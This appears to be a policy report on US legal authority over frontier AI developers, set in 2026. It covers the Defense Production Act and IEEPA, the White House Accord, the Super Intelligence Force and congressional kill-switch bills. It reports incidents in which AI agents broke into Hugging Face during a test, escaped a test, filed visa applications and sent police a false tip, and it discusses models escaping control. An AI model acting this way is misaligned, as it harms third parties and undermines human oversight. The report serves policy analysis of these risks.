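The Defense Production Act limits when the president can control the general distribution of a material. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes that the material must be "scarce and critical" and that the government must be unable to meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A developer could argue that a model is not scarce, because anyone who has the weights can copy them at almost no cost. The government could reply that the computing power needed to run the model is scarce.

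Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the president use loans, purchases and subsidies to increase production of things the country needs for its defence. Trump invoked it for oil production and refining on 22 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. He could use it to pay a developer for something useful, but not to force the developer to cooperate.

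Title VII defines "national defense" to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so the government does not need a war to justify an inquiry into a model that could attack power stations. The title also allows companies to make voluntary agreements that might otherwise break antitrust law, and developers could use these agreements to share safety findings.

### Section 705

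Section 705, also part of Title VII, contains the industrial-information power. It lets the president use regulations or subpoenas to obtain information, require reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony. The information must be necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the act. This includes information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Wilful refusal is a crime, with a maximum penalty of a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. A frontier developer could easily pay the fine, but the risk of prison would matter more to its executives.

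Section 705 also protects companies. If a company requests confidentiality, the government cannot publish the information the company provides unless the president finds that secrecy would harm the national defence. The government must also define the scope and purpose of an inquiry in advance and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. A developer that has been through voluntary review could therefore argue that CAISI or the NSA already has the information.

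Lawyers disagree about how far the power extends. The Biden administration treated frontier AI as an industry the government needed to understand for national defence. On this view, asking whether a model can design a weapon is similar to asking how many missiles a factory can make.

Ball and Frazier read section 705 more narrowly. They say Title VII exists mainly to help administer the rest of the act, and that its information power is for finding weak points in the supply chains a country would need in war. A general system for checking new models has little to do with that purpose. Their objection seems strong against a permanent testing regime, but less so against a single request to a company that already supplies the military.

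### Is the act in force?

As of early December 2026, the Defense Production Act (DPA) is in force, but it will expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. Congress moved the expiry date from 30 September in a temporary spending law (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed the law on 2 September, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*.

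The Defense Production Act lapsed from the end of September 2025 until Congress revived it in November. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), a Congressional Research Service report, lists the few permanent provisions. Section 705, the information power, is not among them, so the president would lose it in a lapse. The law firm Haynes Boone says agencies also cannot issue new priority contracts during a lapse, although work under existing ones can continue.

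In April 2026, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the act for longer, until September 2031, but limit the president's use of Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That limit would have made Hegseth's threat harder to carry out, because Trump would first have had to declare an emergency that plausibly covered a dispute over contract terms. The new conditions would not apply to section 705, so a reporting duty like Biden's would be less affected. The bill had no Senate companion when the Congressional Research Service described it in August.

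### Why IEEPA is a poor fit

IEEPA requires a declared emergency over a foreign threat, and it covers only transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The president can demand reports under oath, but only about those transactions.

The president would have little basis for using emergency powers against an American company that trains a model in America and sells it to Americans. His lawyers could point to any foreign investors or customers the company has, or to foreign hackers who might misuse the model. They might not need a new emergency, since the 2015 emergency over foreign cyberattacks was still in effect when Trump revoked Biden's AI order. But a demand based on foreign customers would most naturally produce information about those customers. Biden's order used IEEPA in this limited way, directing Commerce to propose that American cloud companies report foreigners who rented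 computing power to train large models.

IEEPA also exempts informational materials, so the president cannot use it to regulate or prohibit imports or exports of materials such as books, films and news reports, whatever their format. In 2020, two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. An AI company could argue that its model's answers are informational materials. This argument would help it resist a ban on foreign users more than a demand for reports, because a company can file a report without stopping any exports. It is less clear that the exemption covers the model's weights, which are closer to software than to a book.

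The Supreme Court made ambitious uses of IEEPA harder on 20 February 2026, when it ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the statute's power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it grants a power of great economic or political importance. The other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation.

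The ruling was about tariffs, so it does not prevent the president from blocking transactions with foreigners. But if the power to regulate imports does not include taxing them, the same court would be hard to persuade that a power over foreign transactions includes inspecting American AI models before release. The doctrine could also weaken the case for a broad reading of the DPA. Rozenshtein thinks the DPA would be easier to defend, since Congress plainly meant it to let the president direct parts of the economy, but the defence weakens the further a demand gets from priority access to existing products.

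Lawyers consider the Communications Act of 1934 an even weaker basis for requiring disclosure. Its emergency provisions let the president take over or close radio stations in a national emergency, and wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one. A government lawyer could argue that an AI service depends on such facilities, but the power to control a network does not obviously include the power to examine the software that people reach through it. Ball and Frazier say courts would probably reject such "stretched interpretations" of the Communications Act and IEEPA. They do not explain why, but the wording of both laws supports their view.

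### Three demands on one developer

Suppose a developer has built a model that is very good at hacking. The developer has declined voluntary review and plans to release the model next month. The president could demand its test results, a copy of the weights, or a version retrained to have no limits on use. In each case, a court would first ask whether a statute authorises the demand. If none does, the president would have to rely on his own constitutional powers, which were not enough for Truman in the steel seizure case.

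#### Report the test results

Section 705 is the best basis for this demand. The results are records, the law allows the president to require reports, and he could connect them to the defence of critical infrastructure. Rozenshtein thinks the precedent of Biden's order makes it harder for a company to argue that the DPA does not cover AI at all. But no court reviewed that order, so it does not prove that a new one would be legal.

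The developer could object that the government is violating the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. Courts are usually more tolerant of requirements to disclose plain facts than of ones to express an opinion. A confidential report of how often a model broke into a test network looks purely factual. The objection would be stronger if the government asked the developer to judge whether its model was politically biased or socially harmful.

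Trade secrets are a second concern. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be such property. The case concerned pesticide data that a company had to submit to regulators. The Court found that the government could owe compensation if it disclosed data it had promised to keep secret, but not if the company had submitted the data knowing that disclosure was allowed. A developer would therefore have a fairly weak claim if its results stayed confidential.

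Of the three demands, disclosure would have the best chance in court. Ball and Frazier would still doubt that it would hold up if the president required every developer to report before releasing a model. He would be safer asking a few companies for test results they already have, because an order to run new tests demands work as well as information.

#### Hand over the weights

The government could again cite section 705, which mentions inspecting property as well as records. But inspecting something on a company's premises is different from taking a copy away. Ball and Frazier conclude that compelled disclosure of a model "does not fit neatly into any DPA authorities".

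Title I might work better if the developer already supplies complete models to customers. The government could order and pay for a copy as it would any other product. Anthropic, for example, has supplied versions of Claude that run on the Pentagon's own systems. A company that only lets customers send questions to a model on its own servers could say that it does not sell weights. Under Commerce's regulations, companies can normally refuse a priority order for "an item not supplied", although the department can direct otherwise.

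The government might also try Title I's power to make companies accept contracts. Baker says that some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, believe this power covers contracts for things a company does not ordinarily provide. He argues that if Congress had meant the power to reach that far, it should have said so clearly, and it did not say so.

Free speech would be a less obvious defence here than in the other two cases, since handing over a file does not make a company express a view. But the property objection is strongest here, because a frontier model's commercial value depends largely on competitors not having its weights. If the government took the weights, the developer could seek compensation for its loss, which might be many billions of dollars. The Fifth Amendment would not necessarily prevent the taking if a statute allowed it and the government paid.

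The history of the DPA also weakens the president's case. The act still contained a power to requisition property when the Supreme Court ruled against Truman in 1952, but he had not used its procedure. Congress let that power expire a year later. A court could infer that Congress does not want presidents to seize private property under the DPA, and it would be even less willing to allow a seizure without any statute.

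The demand would therefore probably fail against a developer that does not already distribute its weights. A developer that does would be more vulnerable to it, particularly if the government offered to pay the developer's usual price and accepted its usual conditions.

#### Retrain the model without limits

Hegseth's threat could have meant something milder than retraining. The Pentagon could have demanded Claude with the same weights, under a contract that did not prohibit its use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein finds this a close question. The government would say it was buying an existing product on different terms, and could cite the president's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic would say its limits are part of the product, so it doesn't sell a version without them to anyone.

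Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who later questioned the export directive, said neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

Requiring Anthropic to retrain would be harder to justify, because the company would have to make a different model. The government's best textual argument is that the DPA's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item. But this argument again depends on reading the act to let the government compel a company to make products it does not already make, and the major questions doctrine would encourage judges to read the act narrowly.

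Rozenshtein compares retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused the request because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, which helps courts enforce their orders but gives the government no independent power to compel production. The DPA grants that power, so the government would start from a better position against an AI developer than it had against Apple.

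Training a model could also count as expression. Developers choose which requests it should refuse and which values its answers should reflect, much as an editor decides what to publish. If courts accept the comparison, an order to train those refusals out of Claude would force Anthropic to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some choices about what an algorithm shows people are protected speech, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. Lawyers still disagree about whether it covers AI models.

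Rozenshtein does not predict who would win, but he clearly considers retraining the hardest demand to defend. Property law would help the developer less against this demand than against a demand for the weights, because the developer would keep its original model and could charge for the new one.

Bullock thought that if Anthropic wanted to fight any of these orders under the DPA, it would most likely comply under protest, because refusal can be a crime, and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order. A restraining order would work reasonably well against a demand to retrain a model, since retraining takes time. It would help much less against a demand for weights or test results, because the government would still know whatever it had seen before the judge ruled.

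### The alleged discussion about Nvidia

The Washington Post reported in November that Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg and Michael took part in the alleged discussions about using the DPA to get Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia. The report cited three people familiar with the discussions. One of them, an administration official, said the government could "force Nvidia to shift more of its production to military projects". This would have reduced the company's profits and given the board a reason to reinstate Huang.

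In *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026), an anonymous Pentagon official said that the discussions "never happened" and that none of the three men had made such a proposal. The Post's sources are also anonymous, and neither side has published documents. It is unclear whether anyone passed the idea on to Trump, Vance or the company. According to Attack of the Fanboy, a person familiar with the board's thinking said the board did not see the discussions as a threat.

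The legal case for using the Defense Production Act this way looks weak. Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, who studies the act, said its text did not support forcing Nvidia into government contracts, and that export controls would have been a more effective way to apply pressure. Peter Harrell of Georgetown University could not see how the act would put Huang back in his job. He said that instead of writing regulations, the administration preferred "getting five companies in a room" and telling them what to do.

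The report is relevant even though nothing in it concerned the disclosure of models. Under the alleged plan, the government would have needed only to make its threat expensive enough, whether or not it could win in court. Baker makes the same point about the DPA in general, observing that a possible power can be enough to get an agreement without anyone invoking the law.

Threatening to invoke the Defense Production Act does not always work, as Anthropic's refusal in February shows. Carrying out the threat might have been awkward for the administration, since it was also preparing to call Anthropic a supply-chain risk. As Rozenshtein points out, it is hard to argue that a company's technology is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

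### Who wants compulsion, and who fears it?

The Pentagon has shown the most interest in compelling developers. Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act and Emil Michael has promised to use other powers, but both were trying to get particular companies to cooperate. Neither is known to have proposed requiring all developers to disclose their models.

The oversight advocates want the government to see powerful models, but they have publicly supported only voluntary review. Bessent and Wiles reportedly wanted Trump to take a more hands-on approach, which could mean many things short of invoking the Defense Production Act. Cairncross has argued against a regulatory regime. The advocates also have practical reasons to prefer cooperation, since a developer whose engineers help government testers is more useful than one that discloses only the legal minimum.

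Accelerationists have the clearest reason to fear forced disclosure. Sacks opposed the May draft partly because a voluntary scheme might become mandatory, and Republicans had earlier called Biden's much milder reporting duty "overreach". Libertarians outside the government also worry about the DPA. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, calls the law a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" that presidents of both parties have used to subsidise favoured industries.

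The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* extends the argument to informal pressure. It describes Michael's threat as possible "jawboning", in which officials use threats to get what they could not lawfully order. The article warns that a later administration could use the same methods against a developer whose model it considered "too woke" or a source of misinformation. Conservatives as well as libertarians should worry about this, since a Democratic president could inherit any broad reading of the DPA that Trump's lawyers establish.

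Some people who favour fast development do not object to the act. Before Huang's return, the cryptocurrency investor Balaji Srinivasan suggested "Defense Production Act, but for the restoration of Jensen Huang". Shervin Pishevar, a technology investor who once worked with Michael at Uber, later called the act a useful framework for strengthening American industry if the government applied it properly. Both wanted to help Nvidia, and they might have been less supportive of forcing it to disclose its trade secrets.

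The populist right is the faction most open to binding rules, but it has not settled on a legal route. Hawley prefers legislation, which would take longer than the executive action Bannon wants. But a statute requiring developers to disclose specified information would avoid most of the arguments about what Congress meant in the Defense Production Act of 1950 or the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Developers could still object on First Amendment and trade secret grounds, but they could no longer argue that Congress had never authorized the government to demand the information.

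## What changed after the AI agent incidents of summer 2026?

Support for binding rules spread in the second half of 2026, after AI agents, which carry out tasks without constant human supervision, got into systems outside their developers' control. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that agents built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal test that prompted them to attempt advanced hacking. Hundreds of agents acted together, according to the Wall Street Journal account in Hindustan Times. At Anthropic, a test model filed visa applications with the State Department, and a model sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. No incident had yet caused mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

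### The September argument

In the spring, officials had mainly worried about attackers using a model like Mythos. After the Hugging Face hack, they also feared models that nobody was controlling. Their meetings grew to include the NSA and the CIA, which helped assess threats to infrastructure, and sometimes senior health officials, who discussed biological weapons.

Over the summer, Demis Hassabis, the chief scientist of Google's parent company Alphabet, proposed a new body to the White House that would set standards and prevent harm, funded by AI companies. He compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. Many executives supported the idea, but Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk each told Trump they did not. They questioned who would choose its members and feared it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.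 Trump did not agree to set it up. This account comes from unnamed people familiar with the talks.

The three executives' concern was reasonable, since the companies that understand frontier models best would probably dominate any such body. They also had a commercial interest in keeping power away from competitors and, in Nvidia's case, customers. The comparison with finance had another weakness, because a statute requires brokers to join their regulator, but Trump could not have compelled AI developers to join one by executive order.

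Direct access to Trump probably influenced the outcome more than political donations did. Officials complained to AI companies that it was hard to build a consensus when chief executives disagreed with each other and took their objections straight to the president. Donations don't easily explain the outcome. Huang gave money for Trump's White House ballroom, but OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife have given $25 million to Trump's political operation, and opponents of the new body expected OpenAI to gain from it.

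The industry's divisions became more public in September, when Amodei called for slower development. He warned that agents working together might seize "the entire internet" within a year, perhaps in as little as six months, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. On 14 September Trump replied on social media that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. Hours later he called in to a live recording of the podcast Sacks co-hosts. Huang, on stage, held his phone up to the audience while Trump told them "the robots will not be taking over".

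The boast relies on an argument for presidential discretion, which is that a president who can act against any model he considers dangerous, as Trump's administration did with Fable in June, may not need fixed rules. But he has to learn of the danger first, and in September the government depended on companies to tell it what their agents had done.

Congress was also divided. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their bill. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were drafting another, which would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* attributes what appears to be the same draft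 to Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune was the Senate majority leader, so interest in letting the government block models had spread well beyond the populists. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus while Trump remained opposed.

### What companies promised in the White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

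The name is confusing because "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, but the administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general. In an order issued the same day, Trump told agencies to adopt the term where legally possible and gave the government 60 days to propose a definition.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the main commitments. Each company agreed to:

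- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the controls and receiving the teams' and auditors' reports.

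The promise about hacking is a direct response to the summer's incidents. As quoted, it has no exception for internal tests, so OpenAI would have broken it in the Hugging Face incident.

The accord is voluntary and does not specify what would happen to a company that breaks its promises. Trump has called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or require a single method of testing. Two companies could therefore pass audits of very different difficulty. In the quoted commitments, the auditors report to the company's board, and the company does not promise to send the government their findings or notify it of incidents.

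Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, thinks existing law gives the promises legal weight. According to Curi, Kupor and other officials believe that outside audits and reports to the board have severe implications under securities law. For example, if an auditor warned directors about a dangerous flaw and the company then told investors that its controls were sound, investors might sue for fraud. This gives directors a reason to take an audit seriously. But securities law protects investors, so if an agent damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital would need another basis for a claim.

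The companies also agreed to meet to establish standards and best practices. This adopts part of Hassabis's plan but leaves out the separate organisation, which might have gained power over its members. Zuckerberg, who had opposed that plan, called the accord "a significant positive step". Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories.

The accord also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, so supporters of legislation can argue that Trump has already accepted the possibility.

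### Who sits on the Super Intelligence Force?

Trump announced the Force five days after the signing. The table uses positions that members have taken publicly or that reporters have attributed to them. Neither Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* nor the other reports give a complete official list.

| Person | Role | Position on AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Chair | No clear faction; has moved towards required incident reporting |
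| Emil Michael | Vice chair | Grouped with the China hawks in May and with Sacks in October |
| Scott Kupor | Vice chair | Close to the accelerationists; opposes fixed rules and a slowdown |
| Andrew Ferguson | Vice chair | No clear faction; his agency has proposed overriding some state AI laws |
| Susie Wiles | Member; receives the report with Trump | Oversight advocate |
| Scott Bessent | Member | Oversight advocate |
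| Pete Hegseth | Member | China hawk; reportedly wanted more than voluntary review |
| JD Vance | Member | Mixed; worries about attacks but suspects companies that ask for rules |
| David Sacks | Outside participant | Accelerationist |
| Condoleezza Rice, former secretary of state | Outside participant | Not reported |

The oversight advocates have no vice chair, but Wiles will receive the report. None of the people named comes from the populist right, although Vance shares some of its suspicion of AI companies.

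The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. The White House had not released details when the Journal and Politico reported on a copy. UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*, which relays those reports, lists risks to water, energy, banking, transport, agriculture and emergency services among the charter's subjects. The final report must also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the consequences of excessive regulation. The charter thus includes concerns of both the oversight advocates and the accelerationists.

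Clayton and Cairncross are handling the accord, Michael is building the reporting system, and Kupor is consulting the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries. No separate task for Ferguson has been reported.

The Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to Stan. If these advisers are the president's science council, on which Sacks and Zuckerberg sit, two opponents of new regulation would help assess the risks.

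The Force has 120 days to report, so its report is due about 12 February 2027 if the period began with the charter, or 1 February if it began with Trump's announcement. The new Congress will be sitting by either date. Kupor has suggested that the Force may recommend dividing AI regulation among existing agencies. In an interview on 12 October, he said that officials would not "sit around and wait" for companies to say they had done their work. He wants the government to be able to verify the results of outside audits, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Government verification goes further than the quoted text of the accord.

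Politico reported that several influential Republican senators did not know about the Force before Trump announced it. Democrats such as Lori Trahan objected that a task force is no substitute for legislation.

### Clayton and the visa applications

The Force gave companies their first instructions before it had a charter. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and the rest in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes a department official as saying that the department had processed none of the applications and its systems had not been hacked.

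The incident was much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but this time the model had used a federal website. Anthropic had also known about it since late September. On 9 October the Force's leaders said that notifying the government and repairing any harm was "not optional" for AI companies and "a critical national security obligation". They told Anthropic to be open with the public and to help everyone affected.

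In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. Its legal effect is doubtful because the statement cited no statute and specified no penalty. It mentioned a "memorandum of understanding" with the companies, which probably meant the accord. Under the charter adopted six days later, the Force is reportedly supposed to consider whether companies should be legally required to report breaches, which suggests that its leaders knew they had not yet created such a duty.

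In early October, Clayton said that he expected ways of governing AI to develop through dialogue. He went further on 17 October, saying that the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat" and to know that it is requiring companies to deal with harm, according to MeriTalk (2026). He cited the visa applications as an example of why the Force was considering mandatory reporting.

The change was smaller than Clayton's language suggests. He still wanted "candid and comprehensive" dialogue that would not hold developers back, and he did not propose requiring companies to get permission before releasing a model. He said of AI that hacks websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." Sacks had said much the same about companies' responsibility for their products. They differ over whether the government needs a new way to find out what has happened.

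The Force has yet to explain what companies must report. Developers could be filing reports constantly if every jailbreak counted, but if only serious ones did, officials and companies could disagree about severity, as they did over Fable. Companies may also hesitate to report quickly to Michael, who has threatened export controls against those that do not cooperate. Reports could become evidence against the companies that file them, because the Force expects companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement.

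### The Justice Department task force

The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. An attorney general's memo of 13 October had established it, two days before the White House body adopted its charter. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss co-chair it. MeriTalk reports that members come from the FBI and from divisions that handle criminal, civil, antitrust, fraud and national-security cases.

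The task force will recommend enforcement priorities, stop investigations from interfering with one another and develop guidance on prosecuting crimes that involve AI. At its request, other parts of the department should notify it when they seek to open an investigation, and again before they bring charges or settle a case. National Law Review says the memo does not appear to require the task force's approval. Notifying the task force could still slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another office to approach.

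The memo covers companies engaged in "other unlawful conduct" as well as foreign states and criminals, so developers are not exempt. However, criminal law is hard to apply when an agent breaks into a computer against its developer's wishes, because prosecutors usually have to prove a person's intent. The Hugging Face and visa incidents may therefore fit civil lawsuits better.

The department's task force can also advise on legislation, but the memo asks for proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

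### What changes when Democrats take over Congress

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate on 3 November, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, so some of these voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about frontier models. Voters also approved more than 40 local or state ballot measures restricting data centres.

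From January, Democratic committee chairs can subpoena documents and testimony from AI developers without Trump's consent, and Senator Ed Markey has suggested there will be many such demands. The planned investigations cover chip exports and how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Committees could also request the unpublished framework for reviewing models, but the administration might refuse, citing classification or executive privilege. Companies would find it harder to refuse, so Congress may learn about the framework from them first.

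Democrats have yet to agree on who will lead this work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House committee on AI. Some incoming committee chairs then lobbied against one because it could take over part of their work. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI.

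Congress can also influence policy through spending, for example by giving CAISI more money for tests or refusing to fund lawsuits against state AI laws. A president who objects to a condition in a large spending bill must either accept it or veto the whole bill and risk a shutdown. The cybersecurity agency CISA may benefit before January. On 12 November, Senate appropriators proposed more funding and protections for its staff, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

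New laws will be harder to pass. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans, and Trump could still veto the bill. Overriding a veto would take about 11 more votes than Democrats have in the Senate and 31 more in the House. But in November, House members from both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write legislation and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction.

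Trump's allies will also face more opposition in the states. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and attorney general offices in states including Texas and Ohio. These officials can write and enforce the state AI laws that the administration has been trying to override.

### Who could halt a model?

The main proposals in Congress differ in who can stop a model and what that person has to show first.

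| Proposal | Who could halt a model | What they would have to show | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | A catastrophic incident involving a covered system | In a House committee |
| Frontier Act | Commerce Secretary | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in the House; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | Shown to lawmakers in October |
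| American AI Security Act | NSA, in effect, by recommending changes before release | That the developer had not made the recommended changes | Introduced in the House on 10 November |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, through a general ban and pause | No finding of imminent harm | Introduced in both chambers |

The Kill Switch Act, a bill by the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, followed the Hugging Face attack. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million the previous year. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut these systems down. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day.

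Yet the bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and used an unreleased model. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass the bill before then. Amending the testing exemption would make the bill a better response to the attack that prompted it.

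The Frontier Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or a company's internal use of it in such a case. The secretary would decide what counts as an imminent catastrophic risk, which could lead to disputes like the one in June, when Lutnick's critics thought he had greatly overestimated the danger of the Fable jailbreak.

Anthropic's draft would make a repeat of June much less likely. Only Commerce could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a judge. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The public evidence about Fable would probably not have met the $1 billion threshold. The draft sensibly protects against arbitrary shutdowns, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in proposing it, having suffered one. If agents were spreading through other companies' systems, even a short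 wait for a judge could matter.

The draft would also require outside evaluators to tell Commerce about an imminent danger within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Companies could pay these evaluators if the fee did not depend on the result. Truthout calls this a conflict of interest, although companies pay their financial auditors in much the same way. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who criticised the June directive, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the Frontier Act. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, audits and incident reporting, a step many Democrats oppose.

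The American AI Security Act, by the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would make something like the June review framework compulsory. Developers would give the NSA 30 days of access before release, which could be extended by another 30. They could generally deploy a model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, or if the government missed its deadline. Unlike Trump's order, the bill covers chemical, biological and radiological threats as well as hacking. But since the review comes before deployment, it might come too late to stop an accident during a developer's own tests.

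Bernie Sanders and the Democrat Greg Casar have proposed the most sweeping limits. Their bill would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Trump would almost certainly veto the bill.

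Incident reporting has broader support than any power to halt a model. The Kill Switch Act, the Frontier Act and Anthropic's draft would all require it, and Clayton's Force is considering it. A law that only required reporting would not let officials delay a release, so accelerationists would have less reason to oppose it. It would also create the clear legal duty and penalties that the Force's October statement lacked.

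## Is there one policy behind these decisions, or only shifting influence?

Until Congress passes a law on frontier models, companies and foreign governments have to guess the administration's next steps from its past actions. Observers explain those actions in four ways, and each explanation leads to a different guess.

### Four explanations

The administration says its one policy is to keep general rules light and act on specific security problems. Scott Kupor told Curi that "there is no daylight between the president and anyone else" because they all agree that America needs to win. White House spokesman Kush Desai said officials were working with the industry to "balance cutting-edge innovation with national security concerns", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*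 quotes a senior official who called the June directive "a last resort after begging them for hours". If this account is right, officials would compel a company only over an identified security problem, treat companies with similar problems alike, and stop once the company has fixed the problem.

Some outsiders have made a similar argument. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* that businesses and the armed forces will be slow to adopt models they can't trust, so government testing could help America lead in AI.

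Two weeks later, after Trump cancelled the May signing, the same scholars were much less charitable. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) described a policy "dependent on whomever the president happened to talk to last". The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. One official said Sacks had phoned Trump "unbeknownst to anybody". If this factional explanation is right, decisions should depend on who has access to the president and change when another group reaches him. Desai told Basu that Trump "has always listened to a variety of opinions".

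A different explanation is that Trump prefers personal discretion to general rules, whoever is advising him. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes a system of voluntary frameworks and interventions in particular companies, with few published standards. Trump came close to endorsing this approach when he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. Kupor made a more principled case for it when he told Curi that the worst course would be "to assume a static set of knowledge" and regulate on that basis. If discretion is the aim, we would expect officials to favour measures they can negotiate, keep private and reverse.

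Finally, some critics think the administration uses its powers to punish companies it dislikes. Adam Thierer said in June that its priorities had apparently shifted to "first and foremost taking down Anthropic", according to R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). Judge Lin's ruling supports this view of the Pentagon's actions, but Sacks denied that the export control directive was related to that dispute. If the critics are right, companies on good terms with the White House should get milder treatment for similar conduct.

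### Six decisions compared

| Decision | Trigger | Side that gained | Instrument | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 sales, December 2025 | Argument that sales keep China dependent on American chips | Accelerationists and Nvidia | Export licences | Still allowed; Nvidia has stopped shipments |
| Anthropic ban, 27 February 2026 | Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses | Pentagon | Presidential post and supply-chain designations | Four weeks before a court blocked the ban; one Pentagon order remains |
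| Cancelled signing, 21 May | Objections from Sacks and industry | Accelerationists | Trump's personal decision | 12 days |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | Mythos | Oversight advocates, with a shorter review for accelerationists | Executive order with voluntary review | Still in force |
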